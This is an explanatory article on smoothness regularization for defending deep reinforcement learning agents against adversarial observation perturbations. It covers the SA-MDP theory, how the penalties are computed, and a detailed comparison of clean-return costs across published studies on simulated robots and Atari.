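# Smoothness-regularized reinforcement learning agents: the cost in ordinary performance and the evidence under strong attacks

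## Observation attacks and how smoothness regularizers work

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and takes an action, then the surroundings change and the agent receives a reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the action from the observation. Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to input changes that a person would not notice, which can completely alter the output. For an agent the damage can build up, because one bad action may lead to a situation in which the next bad action does more harm.

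In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a standard agent on the Atari game Pong until it won every match 21 to 0. When they altered each frame before it reached the agent, changing no pixel by more than 1/255 of the brightness range, the agent lost every match 21 to 0.

Training on altered inputs, a defense borrowed from image classification, often makes reinforcement learning agents perform worse. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a simulated one-legged robot during half of its training steps, its average score without any attack was 174, compared with about 3,168 for a robot trained normally.

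Smoothness regularization adds a penalty to the training objective without changing the training data. The penalty grows with how much the agent's action could change if its observation changed slightly. Zhang and colleagues added such a penalty to three existing algorithms, PPO, DDPG and DQN, and called the results SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN (SA for "state-adversarial"). Other groups worked on similar penalties at about the same time, including Shen and colleagues, who wanted agents to generalize better and were not trying to defend against attacks.

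Training an agent this way might lower its reward when nobody attacks, and the agent might still fail against attackers stronger than those its designers tried. The theory behind the penalty does not settle either question.

### The agent and its return

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states s, actions a, a rule p(s′|s, a) for the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′) for that move, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training is a search for a policy with a high return, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Theorems and training algorithms mostly use the discounted sum

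r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

in which later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, the setting in all the 2020 experiments, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Test results are usually plain totals per episode without discounting. The clean return is that total when nobody tampers with the observations.

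The state-value function V(s) measures how good a state s is by the expected discounted return from s onwards under a given policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, classify algorithms by which of these the network learns.

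DQN (deep Q-network) is value-based. Its network outputs one Q-value for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest. Training pulls each Q-value towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value at the next state. DQN suits problems with a short list of actions, such as the joystick positions of an Atari game.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns the policy directly, which suits continuous actions such as the forces that move a robot's joints. The network outputs the mean μ(s) of a Gaussian distribution, with one coordinate per motor, and a covariance matrix Σ, the same in every state, sets the spread around that mean. PPO collects a batch of experience and estimates the advantage A of each action, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average in that state. Write r for the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. PPO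 then maximizes the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where clip holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Good actions become more probable and bad ones less so, and the clipping removes the incentive to move the policy far on the strength of a single batch.

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) also handles continuous actions, but its policy has no randomness. One network outputs a single action, a second estimates that action's Q-value, and training adjusts the first network to raise the second's estimate.

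### An adversary between sensor and network

Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) to describe attacks on observations. It adds to the ordinary MDP a set B(s) of admissible observations for each state s. In state s, an adversary ν picks ŝ = ν(s) from B(s). The agent receives ŝ and draws its action from π(·|ŝ), but the reward and next state depend on that action and the true s. In their example of a car that navigates by GPS, a false reading doesn't change the car's position but can make it steer into a wall.

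Older models fit observation attacks poorly. In a robust MDP, the adversary changes the transition probabilities, as if a robot's mass had changed, but the agent still observes the true state. In a two-player game, the opponent's moves change the true state. In a partially observable MDP, the agent's observations are imperfect, but they come from fixed probabilities, which can't describe an adversary that picks the worst observation each time.

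Without a limit on B(s) the problem is trivial, since an adversary that could show the agent anything would leave it effectively blind. The usual limit is a box around the true state,

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }.

The ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity") of a change is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. The adversary can therefore alter every coordinate at once, each by at most the budget ε (epsilon), and can choose new alterations at every step. On Atari games, Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For PPO agents on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, they first normalized the observation, so a budget of 0.075 is a small fraction of a coordinate's typical variation. They used 0.075 for Humanoid and the one-legged Hopper, and 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d.

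The adversary in this definition looks only at the current state and always responds to a given state in the same way. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) restates the model with an adversary that may randomize, but randomizing does not make it stronger. A lemma in the 2020 paper shows that, when the agent's policy is fixed, finding the strongest adversary is an ordinary MDP whose actions are the admissible observations and whose reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Ordinary MDPs have deterministic optimal policies, so the SA-MDP has a deterministic strongest adversary.

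The lemma implies that anyone who can train an agent by reinforcement learning can, in principle, train an attacker the same way. Such an attacker maximizes damage over the whole episode, so it may choose a perturbation that does no immediate harm but makes the agent fall twenty steps later.

The reverse problem, finding the best policy against the best adversary, is harder. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to prove that there is not always a policy that is best in every state. They instead study the more modest question of how much a given policy can lose.

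### How much an adversary can take away

Their answer rests on the total variation distance between two probability distributions. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) gives the standard definition: the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Write TV for it, V(s) for the agent's value without an adversary and Ṽ(s) for its value under the strongest one. The theorem of 2020 is

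max over s of [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max over s and over ŝ in B(s) of TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ),

where

α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · max|R|

and max|R| is the largest absolute reward in a single step. The constant α does not depend on the policy. If no admissible perturbation changes the distribution of actions much, then no adversary can cost the agent much. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) contains a related theorem for policies that are Lipschitz in the state, meaning that the action distribution changes at most in proportion to the change in the state. That result needs no smoothness in the transitions or the rewards. This is a real attraction, since robots that hit the ground and games in which a life ends are not smooth at all.

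The theorem's bound is loose because α is so large. At γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, so α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802 times the largest reward. A discounted return always lies between −100 and +100 times the largest reward, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 times that reward. The theorem gives a tighter limit than this only if the total variation distance stays below 200/19,802, or about 1 percent, in every state. At a distance of 5 percent, it caps the loss at 990 times the largest reward, almost five times the maximum possible loss. At 0.1 percent, the cap would be a useful 20 or so times the largest reward, but a distance that small is very hard to reach.

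To see where the factor of 20,000 comes from, suppose the distance is δ. One can then pair the random draws of the attacked and unattacked policies so that they pick the same action with probability 1 − δ, and the attack changes the action at that step only with probability δ. At worst, the change moves the agent from the best possible future to the worst, a loss of 200. Discounting leaves the equivalent of 100 steps at which this might happen, and 100 times 200 is 20,000. The bound thus assumes that every changed action is catastrophic, though in most environments most are not.

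A 1 percent limit is strict for a robot's controls. Two Gaussians with the same spread are 1 percent apart when their means differ by about 2.5 percent of a standard deviation. If a motor command runs from −1 to 1 and the policy's standard deviation is 0.4, the mean command may move by no more than 0.01 in any state, under any admissible perturbation. DQN's policy is deterministic, so the distance is 0 where the top action stays the same and 1 where it changes. A single state in which the adversary can change the action therefore makes the bound useless.

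Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, made two revisions to the theorem. One replaces the 2020 constant, which they call incorrect, with 2 max|R|/(1 − γ)². A comparison of the two papers shows that the original proof, which starts from a two-term theorem by Achiam and colleagues (2017), omits a division by 1 − γ in the first term. The correction hardly matters at γ = 0.99, where it raises α from 19,802 to 20,000. With the correct constant, the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1 − γ, so an agent with a longer horizon faces a stricter condition. At γ = 0.999, the distance must be below 0.1 percent.

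Their other, more important change is to replace the largest distance over all states with the average over the states that the unattacked policy visits, weighting earlier steps more heavily, so a few vulnerable states no longer make the bound useless. For a DQN agent, the average distance is the weighted share of steps at which some admissible perturbation can change the action, and the bound starts to help when that share falls below 1 percent.

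Even in this form, the theorem can guide training but rarely gives a usable number. It also limits only the drop in return, so a policy that ignores its observations loses no return under attack but may still collect very little reward. Zhang and colleagues considered computing a guaranteed return for each agent but judged it impossible for most tasks, because the dynamics and rewards are too complex to bound step by step. Robustness therefore has to be measured by attacking the agent and recording its return. This measurement is biased toward overestimating robustness, because a stronger attack may lower the return further.

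### Three penalties from one bound

The regularizers of SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN are all meant to reduce the total variation distance on the right-hand side of the theorem. They have different forms because the three algorithms represent actions differently.

Take PPO first. Total variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues bound it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, through the inequality TV ≤ √(KL/2). Between two Gaussians the KL divergence has a closed form with four terms: the logarithm of a ratio of determinants of the covariance matrices, a trace, a squared distance between the means, and minus the number of action coordinates, all multiplied by one half. In PPO the covariance is the same in every state. The logarithm is then zero, the trace equals the number of coordinates,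 and it cancels the last term. What remains is

½ ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) ).

With a diagonal Σ this is half the sum, over the motors, of the squared change in the mean command divided by the variance of that command. The SA-PPO regularizer finds the largest value of this expression over all ŝ in the box around each sampled state and adds these values up. Training then minimizes

PPO loss + κ × regularizer.

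The weight κ (kappa) sets how strongly the penalty limits the policy's response to its observations. Zhang and colleagues chose it from six values between 0.003 and 1.

DDPG's policy puts all probability on one action, so the total variation distance is 1 even when two actions differ only in the sixth decimal place. To get a distance that shrinks smoothly, Zhang and colleagues consider the policy with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to its action. For small changes, the total variation distance between two such smoothed policies is proportional to the Euclidean distance between their actions divided by σ, or ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖/σ. The SA-DDPG regularizer is the sum, over sampled states, of the largest distance between the action at s and the action at any ŝ in the box. Their formula includes a factor of √(2/π)/σ, which assumes a definition of total variation twice as large as the one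 in their theorem. This does not affect training, because κ absorbs any constant factor. The scale of κ is therefore arbitrary, and a value from one algorithm means little in another. For SA-DDPG, the search ran from 0.1 to 3 on two small tasks and from 30 to 1,000 on the rest.

For DQN a distance that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues substitute a hinge loss, a standard device from classification. Let b be the action with the highest Q-value at the true observation s. For each sampled state the regularizer is

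max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ b of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, b) ], −c },

with c a small positive constant. The inner part asks by how much some rival action could overtake b under the worst perturbation. Say the worst admissible frame gives b a Q-value of 4.7 and a rival 4.9. The penalty is 0.2, and its gradient pushes the two values apart in favour of b. Once b leads every rival by at least c throughout the box, the expression sits at its floor of −c and exerts no further pull. The Q-values themselves may still vary with the observation as long as their order at the top holds. SA-DQN thus constrains a choice, where SA-PPO and SA-DDPG constrain a magnitude.

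These penalties differ from the theorem in several ways. They sum over sampled states instead of taking the maximum over all states, a step that the 2026 version of the bound justifies better than the original did. They also use a tuned κ instead of the enormous α, and the KL divergence or the hinge instead of the total variation distance. More important for what follows, none of the three formulas includes the reward. The penalty is the same for a change of action that would topple the robot as for an equally large change that would make no difference. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) lists this as a limitation of the method, which works state by state and does not account for how the effects of perturbations accumulate along an episode. An attacker trained on whole episodes exploits that accumulation.

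Applying the full penalty to an untrained network may stop it from learning anything, so the penalty is introduced gradually. In SA-PPO, the budget used in training rises linearly from zero to its final value over the first three quarters of the run. SA-DQN trains for 1.5 million steps without any penalty, raises the budget over the next 4 million, and keeps it at full strength for the last half million. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) combines the SA-PPO regularizer with training on attacked observations. It holds κ at zero for the first part of training and then raises it. In their paper on the bound, Andam and colleagues treat a fixed κ as a special case of constrained optimization and let the weight change during training, so that it rises while the agent fails a robustness requirement and falls once the agent meets it.

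### Finding the worst perturbation

Each regularizer contains a maximization inside a minimization. Before the optimizer can reduce the largest possible change in the action, something has to find that largest change, for every sampled state in every round of training. The natural tool is gradient ascent: start at the true observation s and move ŝ uphill. For SA-PPO this fails at the first step. The gradient of the quadratic expression (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) with respect to ŝ is

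2 Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) ),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of μ at ŝ. At ŝ = s the bracket is zero, so the whole gradient is zero, however sensitive the network may be. The unperturbed observation is the bottom of a bowl: the action has not changed at all there, and it can only change more elsewhere. A search that starts at the bottom and follows the slope stays put, the estimated change is zero, and the penalty vanishes from training.

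A toy network illustrates the problem and both remedies. The observation is a single number whose true value is 0, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.1. The network has two hidden units. One outputs the perturbed observation ŝ when ŝ is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for −ŝ. The action is their sum, |ŝ|, so the squared change in the action is ŝ². Its slope at ŝ = 0 is zero, but its maximum over the allowed range is 0.01, reached at ŝ = ±0.1.

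Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, gets off the bottom by adding random noise to every step:

ŝₖ₊₁ = proj( ŝₖ + η ∇R(ŝₖ) + √(2η/β) ξ ).

Here R is the expression to maximize, η is the step size, ξ is a draw from a standard Gaussian, and β sets the amount of noise; proj moves the point back into the box if a step takes it outside. (The 2020 paper prints a minus sign before the gradient, which would decrease R.) In the toy network, any nudge away from 0 gives a nonzero slope, and the search climbs to one end of the box. Zhang and colleagues ran 10 such steps per state for SA-PPO and 5 for SA-DDPG. In a real network the surface has many peaks, and the search may stop on a low one. Since SGLD returns the change at one ŝ, its result is a lower bound on the true maximum. Training can make that result small while SGLD misses a worse perturbation elsewhere in the box.

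Convex relaxation avoids the search. It follows the whole box through the network, layer by layer, and computes limits that the output cannot exceed. The linear parts of a network are easy to bound, but the activation functions are harder, so the method replaces the exact curve of each one with a simpler convex region that contains it. This region admits some combinations that the network could never produce, so the limits are valid but too wide. In the toy network, each hidden unit ranges from 0 to 0.1. The crudest version of the method, interval bound propagation, adds these ranges and gives the action a range from 0 to 0.2. The action never actually exceeds 0.1, because the two units are never active together. The estimated squared change is therefore 0.04, four times the true maximum.

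For SA-PPO, the software returns a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of the mean action, and the penalty uses whichever limit is further from μ(s). This gives an upper bound on the inner maximum, so when training lowers the bound to some level, the true maximum is guaranteed to be no higher. SGLD cannot provide this guarantee. Researchers can also use the limits to prove that certain actions cannot change within the budget. If the bound is loose, however, it penalizes the network for changes that no perturbation could cause. Zhang and colleagues avoided pure interval propagation, which other researchers had found unstable in training, and used a tighter combination of methods that takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

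The squared change is flat at ŝ = s, but SA-DQN's hinge compares the Q-values of two different actions at the same ŝ, and the difference between them generally has a nonzero slope there. Projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the box after each, can therefore start from the true observation without added noise. It gives a lower estimate for the same reason SGLD does. Both projected gradient descent and convex relaxation make training on Atari much slower. On one graphics card, Zhang and colleagues took about 15 hours to train a vanilla DQN agent, compared with about 40 hours for SA-DQN with projected gradient descent and 50 with convex relaxation.

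The size of the gap between the two estimates in practice has only recently become clear. In their importance-sampling paper, Andam and colleagues trained an agent with convex relaxation and tracked the estimate that ten steps of SGLD would have given during training. They describe the gap as huge. Some of it must come from looseness in the upper bound, but SGLD also underestimates the change. A third solver, power iteration, starts at a random point close to s, takes the sign of the gradient there and jumps to the corresponding corner of the box. One iteration gave a better estimate than ten steps of SGLD. Power iteration also measures the change at an actual point in the box, so SGLD must have missed perturbations that cause a larger change.

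They also report that the original code mis-scales the noise term in SGLD. Early in training, while the schedule keeps the budget close to zero, the noise becomes so small that the method is nearly plain gradient ascent from the one point where the gradient is zero. Most later codebases build on that code and inherited the error. The error cannot have disabled the penalty throughout training, since the SGLD agents of 2020 resisted the attacks in their own paper much better than vanilla agents did. But "SA-PPO" in a results table can refer to agents whose penalty was well below the one in the formula. A comparison between an SGLD agent and a convex-relaxation agent therefore compares two strengths of regularization as well as two solvers, even at the same κ.

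## How much clean return the regularized agents lose

At least three studies have compared the clean returns of SA-PPO and vanilla PPO on simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues made the first comparison in 2020. In 2021, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* added two robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. For *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025), Li, Lv and colleagues trained new agents of both kinds on the four robots used in the 2021 study.

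The table gives the mean clean return and standard deviation over 50 test episodes. The last column is the difference in clean return between the SA-PPO agent and the vanilla agent from the same study.

| Year and solver | Robot | Vanilla PPO | SA-PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, SGLD | Hopper | 3,168 ± 542 | 3,523 ± 329 | +11% |
| 2020, convex | Hopper | 3,168 ± 542 | 3,704 ± 2 | +17% |
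| 2020, SGLD | Walker2d | 4,620 ± 38 | 4,912 ± 189 | +6% |
| 2020, convex | Walker2d | 4,620 ± 38 | 4,487 ± 61 | −3% |
| 2020, SGLD | Humanoid | 5,271 ± 1,074 | 6,624 ± 26 | +26% |
| 2020, convex | Humanoid | 5,271 ± 1,074 | 6,401 ± 157 | +21% |
| 2021, convex | Hopper | 3,167 ± 542 | 3,705 ± 2 | +17% |
| 2021, convex | Walker2d | 4,472 ± 635 | 4,487 ± 61 | +0.3% |
| 2021, convex | Ant | 5,687 ± 758 | 4,292 ± 384 | −25% |
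| 2021, convex | HalfCheetah | 7,117 ± 98 | 3,632 ± 20 | −49% |
| 2025 | Hopper | 3,081 ± 638 | 3,518 ± 272 | +14% |
| 2025 | Walker2d | 4,662 ± 22 | 4,875 ± 278 | +5% |
| 2025 | Ant | 5,381 ± 1,308 | 5,367 ± 94 | −0.3% |
| 2025 | HalfCheetah | 5,048 ± 526 | 4,780 ± 1,456 | −5% |

In 2020 the smoothness penalty did not seem to reduce clean return. SA-PPO scored higher than PPO without the penalty in five of six comparisons and 3 percent lower in the other. The largest gain was on Humanoid, a human-shaped robot whose observation has 376 coordinates, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that a robust objective can help even without an attack. In tests on two more robots a year later, the penalty reduced clean return by a quarter on Ant and by half on HalfCheetah. The 2025 agents lose almost nothing on either robot.

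The 2020 and 2021 studies report the same SA-PPO figures for Hopper and Walker2d to within rounding, including the standard deviations, so they almost certainly describe the same agents. The 2021 study therefore adds new evidence on clean return only for Ant and HalfCheetah, and SA-PPO loses return on both.

Those two robots also had a budget of 0.15, at least twice that of the other robots, which should make the penalty reduce their return more. But the budget cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues used the same budgets and found hardly any loss.

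### Which agents the researchers reported

Two PPO runs with identical settings can produce very different agents, so it matters how a study picks the one it reports. Zhang and colleagues took their PPO settings for Hopper and Walker2d from an earlier grid search on vanilla agents and used them unchanged for SA-PPO, apart from κ. They trained agents for 2 million steps on Hopper and Walker2d and 10 million on Humanoid. Each row of their results table describes one agent, but they also trained at least 15 agents per setting and plotted the median and quartiles of the return during training. In these plots, the SA-PPO agents had higher returns than the vanilla ones on Humanoid and showed almost no drop on Hopper and Walker2d. The plots are better evidence about the method than the table because they cover many runs.

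In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the clean return of 3,632 for HalfCheetah comes from the agent with median robustness. The researchers trained 21 agents per setup, put each through four kinds of attack, ranked the agents by their lowest return, and reported the middle one. Because the ranking did not use clean return, the median clean return of the 21 agents could be higher or lower than 3,632.

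They chose κ in a similar way. They tried values from one millionth to 1, trained 21 agents at each, and kept the value whose median agent did best under its worst attack. Under this rule, a κ that adds a little robustness is chosen over a smaller one even if it greatly reduces clean return. The 49 percent loss on HalfCheetah was measured at the κ that gave the most robustness, and a smaller κ might have reduced clean return much less. The solver was convex relaxation, which gives a larger penalty than SGLD at the same κ.

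Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method, using the official code and identical settings, and reported the median performance. They tuned the penalty weight separately for each method. They do not say in the main text what they tuned it for, or whether they chose the median run by clean or attacked return. They were promoting a rival method and had no obvious reason to favor SA-PPO, which makes SA-PPO's good results more credible.

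Their SA-PPO results also depend on which solver they used. They describe SA-PPO with both a gradient search and a convex relaxation but report only one row of results for it. Its clean returns on Hopper and Walker2d are within 1 percent of the 2020 SGLD agents' returns and further from those of the convex agents. This is consistent with a gradient search, which would mean a weaker effective penalty than in 2021, but two similar averages are weak evidence.

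On HalfCheetah, a lighter penalty may explain why the 2025 agent lost less clean return than the 2021 agent, since it was also less robust. Against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the 2025 agent had a return of 1,443, compared with 3,028 for the 2021 agent. On Ant, the 2025 agent did better both without an attack and against that kind of attacker, where its return was 4,227 compared with 2,511. A lighter penalty therefore cannot explain the recovery in clean return on Ant, unless the attackers of 2025 were weaker.

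### The strength of the vanilla agent

A percentage loss depends as much on the vanilla agent as on the regularized one. The vanilla HalfCheetah agent of 2025 scored 5,048, which is 29 percent below the 7,117 of its 2021 counterpart. Pairing each SA-PPO agent with each vanilla agent gives four different answers:

| HalfCheetah | Against vanilla of 2021 (7,117) | Against vanilla of 2025 (5,048) |
|---|---|---|
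| SA-PPO of 2021 (3,632) | −49% | −28% |
| SA-PPO of 2025 (4,780) | −33% | −5% |

Between the two studies, the gap between the vanilla and SA-PPO agents shrank from 3,485 points to 268. Of that 3,217-point reduction, 2,069 points, or nearly two thirds, come from a weaker vanilla agent, and the other 1,148 come from a better SA-PPO agent. A user who can already train a HalfCheetah agent to a return of 7,000 would still lose a third of that return by switching to the 2025 SA-PPO agent.

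On Ant, by contrast, the gap shrank mostly because the SA-PPO agent improved, which accounts for 1,075 of the 1,381 points. The 2025 SA-PPO agent would score about 6 percent below the stronger vanilla agent from 2021. Both calculations assume that the two groups used equivalent versions of the simulated robots.

It is unclear why the vanilla HalfCheetah agents differ so much. In 2021 the researchers ran a grid search over learning rates and an exploration bonus for the vanilla agents on HalfCheetah and Ant. That search may explain some of the difference, and software and chance may explain the rest.

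Walker2d is a milder example. The SA-PPO agent, very likely the same one in both comparisons, scores 3 percent below the 2020 vanilla agent and slightly above the 2021 one, only because the second vanilla agent was a little worse than the first.

Tuning can move the baseline even further. When Zhang and colleagues first trained vanilla PPO on Humanoid with the published settings, its return was only about 2,000 after 10 million steps. They searched again, lowered the learning rates, and got about 5,000. SA-PPO reached high returns under both the old and new settings. Had they kept the old ones, they could have reported more than three times the vanilla return instead of a gain of 26 percent. Their extra work on the baseline made the comparison fairer, but yet more tuning might remove some of the remaining gain. The results more firmly support the conclusion that SA-PPO was less sensitive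 than vanilla PPO to the learning rate on this robot.

### Variation between episodes and between runs

Each standard deviation in the table is calculated over 50 episodes of a single trained agent, so dividing it by the square root of 50, about 7, gives the standard error of that agent's mean. For HalfCheetah in 2025, the standard errors are 206 for SA-PPO, 74 for vanilla PPO, and 219 for the difference between them. The observed difference is 268, and a rough 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 14 percent to a gain of 3 percent, so the test does not show which agent is better, even for these two particular agents. For Ant in 2025, the observed change is −0.3 percent, but the interval runs from a loss of 7 percent to a gain of nearly as much.

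In the 2021 results, by contrast, the SA-PPO agents on Ant and HalfCheetah clearly performed worse than the vanilla agents they were compared with. The Ant difference of 1,395 points is almost 12 standard errors, and the standard error of the HalfCheetah difference is only 14 points.

These errors leave out the variation between training runs, so they can't establish whether SA-PPO was worse as a method. The two vanilla HalfCheetah agents are supposed to represent the same algorithm on the same robot, yet they are 2,069 points apart, about 27 standard errors. Given that gap, a difference of 5 or 10 percent between one SA-PPO agent and one vanilla agent is very little evidence about the penalty's effect. The right comparison would use the spread of clean returns over all 17 or 21 runs, which Zhang and colleagues plotted for Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. For Ant and HalfCheetah, the 2021 results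 contain one agent per method.

One of those agents, the SA-PPO Ant of 2021, averaged 4,292 on clean observations but 4,986 when the researchers added random noise to them. They do not explain the difference, which is about eight standard errors. If the noisy figure better reflects the agent's ability, its loss would be 12 percent rather than 25.

Regularized agents' returns also often vary less from one episode to the next. In the 2020 results, the standard deviation fell from 542 to 2 on Hopper and from 1,074 to 26 on Humanoid. In the 2025 results, it fell from 1,308 to 94 on Ant. Someone who cares about bad episodes might prefer such an agent even if its mean return is the same. But there are exceptions, such as HalfCheetah in the 2025 results, where the standard deviation rose from 526 to 1,456, probably because some episodes went badly wrong.

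### Heavier penalties and other robust methods

Changing only κ, with the same method and robot, can turn a gain in clean return into a large loss. With κ at 0.03, the Hopper agent in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* scored 17 percent above the vanilla agent. With κ at 1, its clean return was 1,436, which is 55 percent below the vanilla agent's. Any percentage given for the loss in clean return from smoothness regularization therefore needs to come with the κ that produced it and the reason for choosing that κ.

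The same study contains evidence that a smoothness penalty need not ruin HalfCheetah. The researchers also trained agents by a scheme called ATLA, which alternates between improving the agent and improving an attacker. These agents had an LSTM, a network with a memory of past observations. Adding a smoothness penalty, with two steps of SGLD as the solver, changed their clean returns as follows:

| Robot | ATLA with LSTM | With smoothness penalty | Change |
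|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,487 | 3,291 | −6% |
| Walker2d | 3,920 | 3,842 | −2% |
| Ant | 5,612 | 5,359 | −5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,766 | 6,157 | +7% |

The HalfCheetah agent with the penalty scored 70 percent more than the plain SA-PPO agent. That comparison is uneven because the ATLA agents had a different network and trained for 5 million steps on this robot, while SA-PPO trained for 2 million. The comparison between the table's two columns is fairer, though the researchers retuned some of the attacker's and agent's settings between them. It suggests that adding the penalty to agents that already train under attack lowers their clean return by a few percent.

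The small losses reported in 2025 also do not extend to every robust method. Li and colleagues trained RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO, which also penalize changes in the agent's response. RADIAL-PPO builds its penalty from interval bounds, and WocaR-PPO combines a KL penalty like SA-PPO's with an estimate of the worst return an attack could cause. RADIAL-PPO lost 46 percent of the vanilla return on Walker2d and 19 percent on Ant, while WocaR-PPO lost 9 percent on Walker2d and 24 percent on Ant. Each lost about 6 percent on HalfCheetah, close to SA-PPO's figure, and both gained on Hopper. Their own method, BAR-PPO, trains the agent under perturbations chosen to change its action distribution as much as possible. It gained on Hopper and Walker2d but lost 4 percent on HalfCheetah and 7 percent on Ant. SA-PPO had the highest clean return of the four robust methods on both Walker2d and Ant.

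Agents lost the most clean return when they were trained without the penalty, directly for return under the strongest adversary. Their clean return fell by 32 percent on Hopper, 55 percent on Walker2d, 68 percent on Ant and 72 percent on HalfCheetah. SA-PPO's losses were mild by comparison.

### SA-DDPG

Zhang and colleagues also tested the same penalty on DDPG, a less reliable algorithm. They trained 11 agents per setting on five tasks and reported the agent with the median return under its strongest attack. As in the 2021 study of PPO, they did not select the reported agent by its clean return. They chose κ from four values on each task. Vanilla and regularized agents both trained for 2 million steps, with the penalty turned off for the regularized agents' first million.

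| Task | Vanilla DDPG | SA-DDPG, SGLD | SA-DDPG, convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 ± 850 | 2,186 ± 534 (+47%) | 2,254 ± 430 (+52%) |
| Hopper | 3,302 ± 762 | 3,068 ± 223 (−7%) | 3,128 ± 453 (−5%) |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| Reacher | −4.37 ± 1.54 | −5.38 ± 1.74 | −5.24 ± 2.06 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 ± 1,418 | 3,318 ± 680 (+77%) | 4,540 ± 1,562 (+143%) |

In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target, and the return is always negative because it penalizes distance and effort. The regularized agents did worse, with a total penalty 23 percent larger under SGLD and 20 percent larger under convex relaxation. In Inverted Pendulum, where a cart balances a pole, every agent reached a return of 1,000, so the task does not distinguish the methods.

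The large gains on Ant and Walker2d are due in large part to weak baselines. On Walker2d, vanilla PPO reaches about 4,600, while vanilla DDPG scored 1,870 with a standard deviation three quarters as large. Zhang and colleagues' DDPG matched or beat published results, so the weakness is in the algorithm rather than their implementation. The penalty apparently helped DDPG learn walking tasks that it otherwise learns badly. That is useful to someone committed to DDPG, but it does not show that smoothness improves an agent that already walks well. On Hopper and Reacher, where vanilla DDPG was already competent, SA-DDPG scored lower with both solvers. The Hopper losses are small enough that 50 episodes barely distinguish them from zero, at about 2.1 standard errors with SGLD and 1.4 with convex relaxation. The Reacher losses are somewhat clearer, at 3.1 and 2.4.

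## Why smoothness can lower return, and when it need not

A smoothness penalty lowers return little when similar observations call for similar actions. It lowers return much more when two observations within the perturbation budget of each other call for different actions. The agent must then either respond to the difference, which an adversary can exploit, or ignore it and act worse on clean observations. Researchers disagree about how often this conflict arises in real tasks.

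### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues constructed a tiny task in which the choice is unavoidable. There are three states, S1, S2 and S3, and in each the agent can stay or move. Moving leads from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of S1 and 1 for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary may show it any of the three states. (The transition list in the paper's appendix differs from these rules, but the values given there match them.)

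The table gives the discounted return from each starting state at γ = 0.99. The last row follows from the same rules but is not in the appendix.

| Policy | Clean return from S1, S2, S3 | Return under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Flip a coin everywhere | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
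| Move one time in ten everywhere | 61, 66, 63 | 61, 66, 63 |

Without an attack, the first policy is the best and earns 1 at every step. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary shows S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays, and shows S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so the agent moves. The other four policies ignore their observations, so the adversary cannot influence them.

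No policy in this task is best from every state. To earn 100 from S2 and S3 under attack, the agent must stay there whatever it observes. This means it must stay even when it observes S1, so it earns nothing if it starts in S1, where choosing each action with equal probability would have earned 50.

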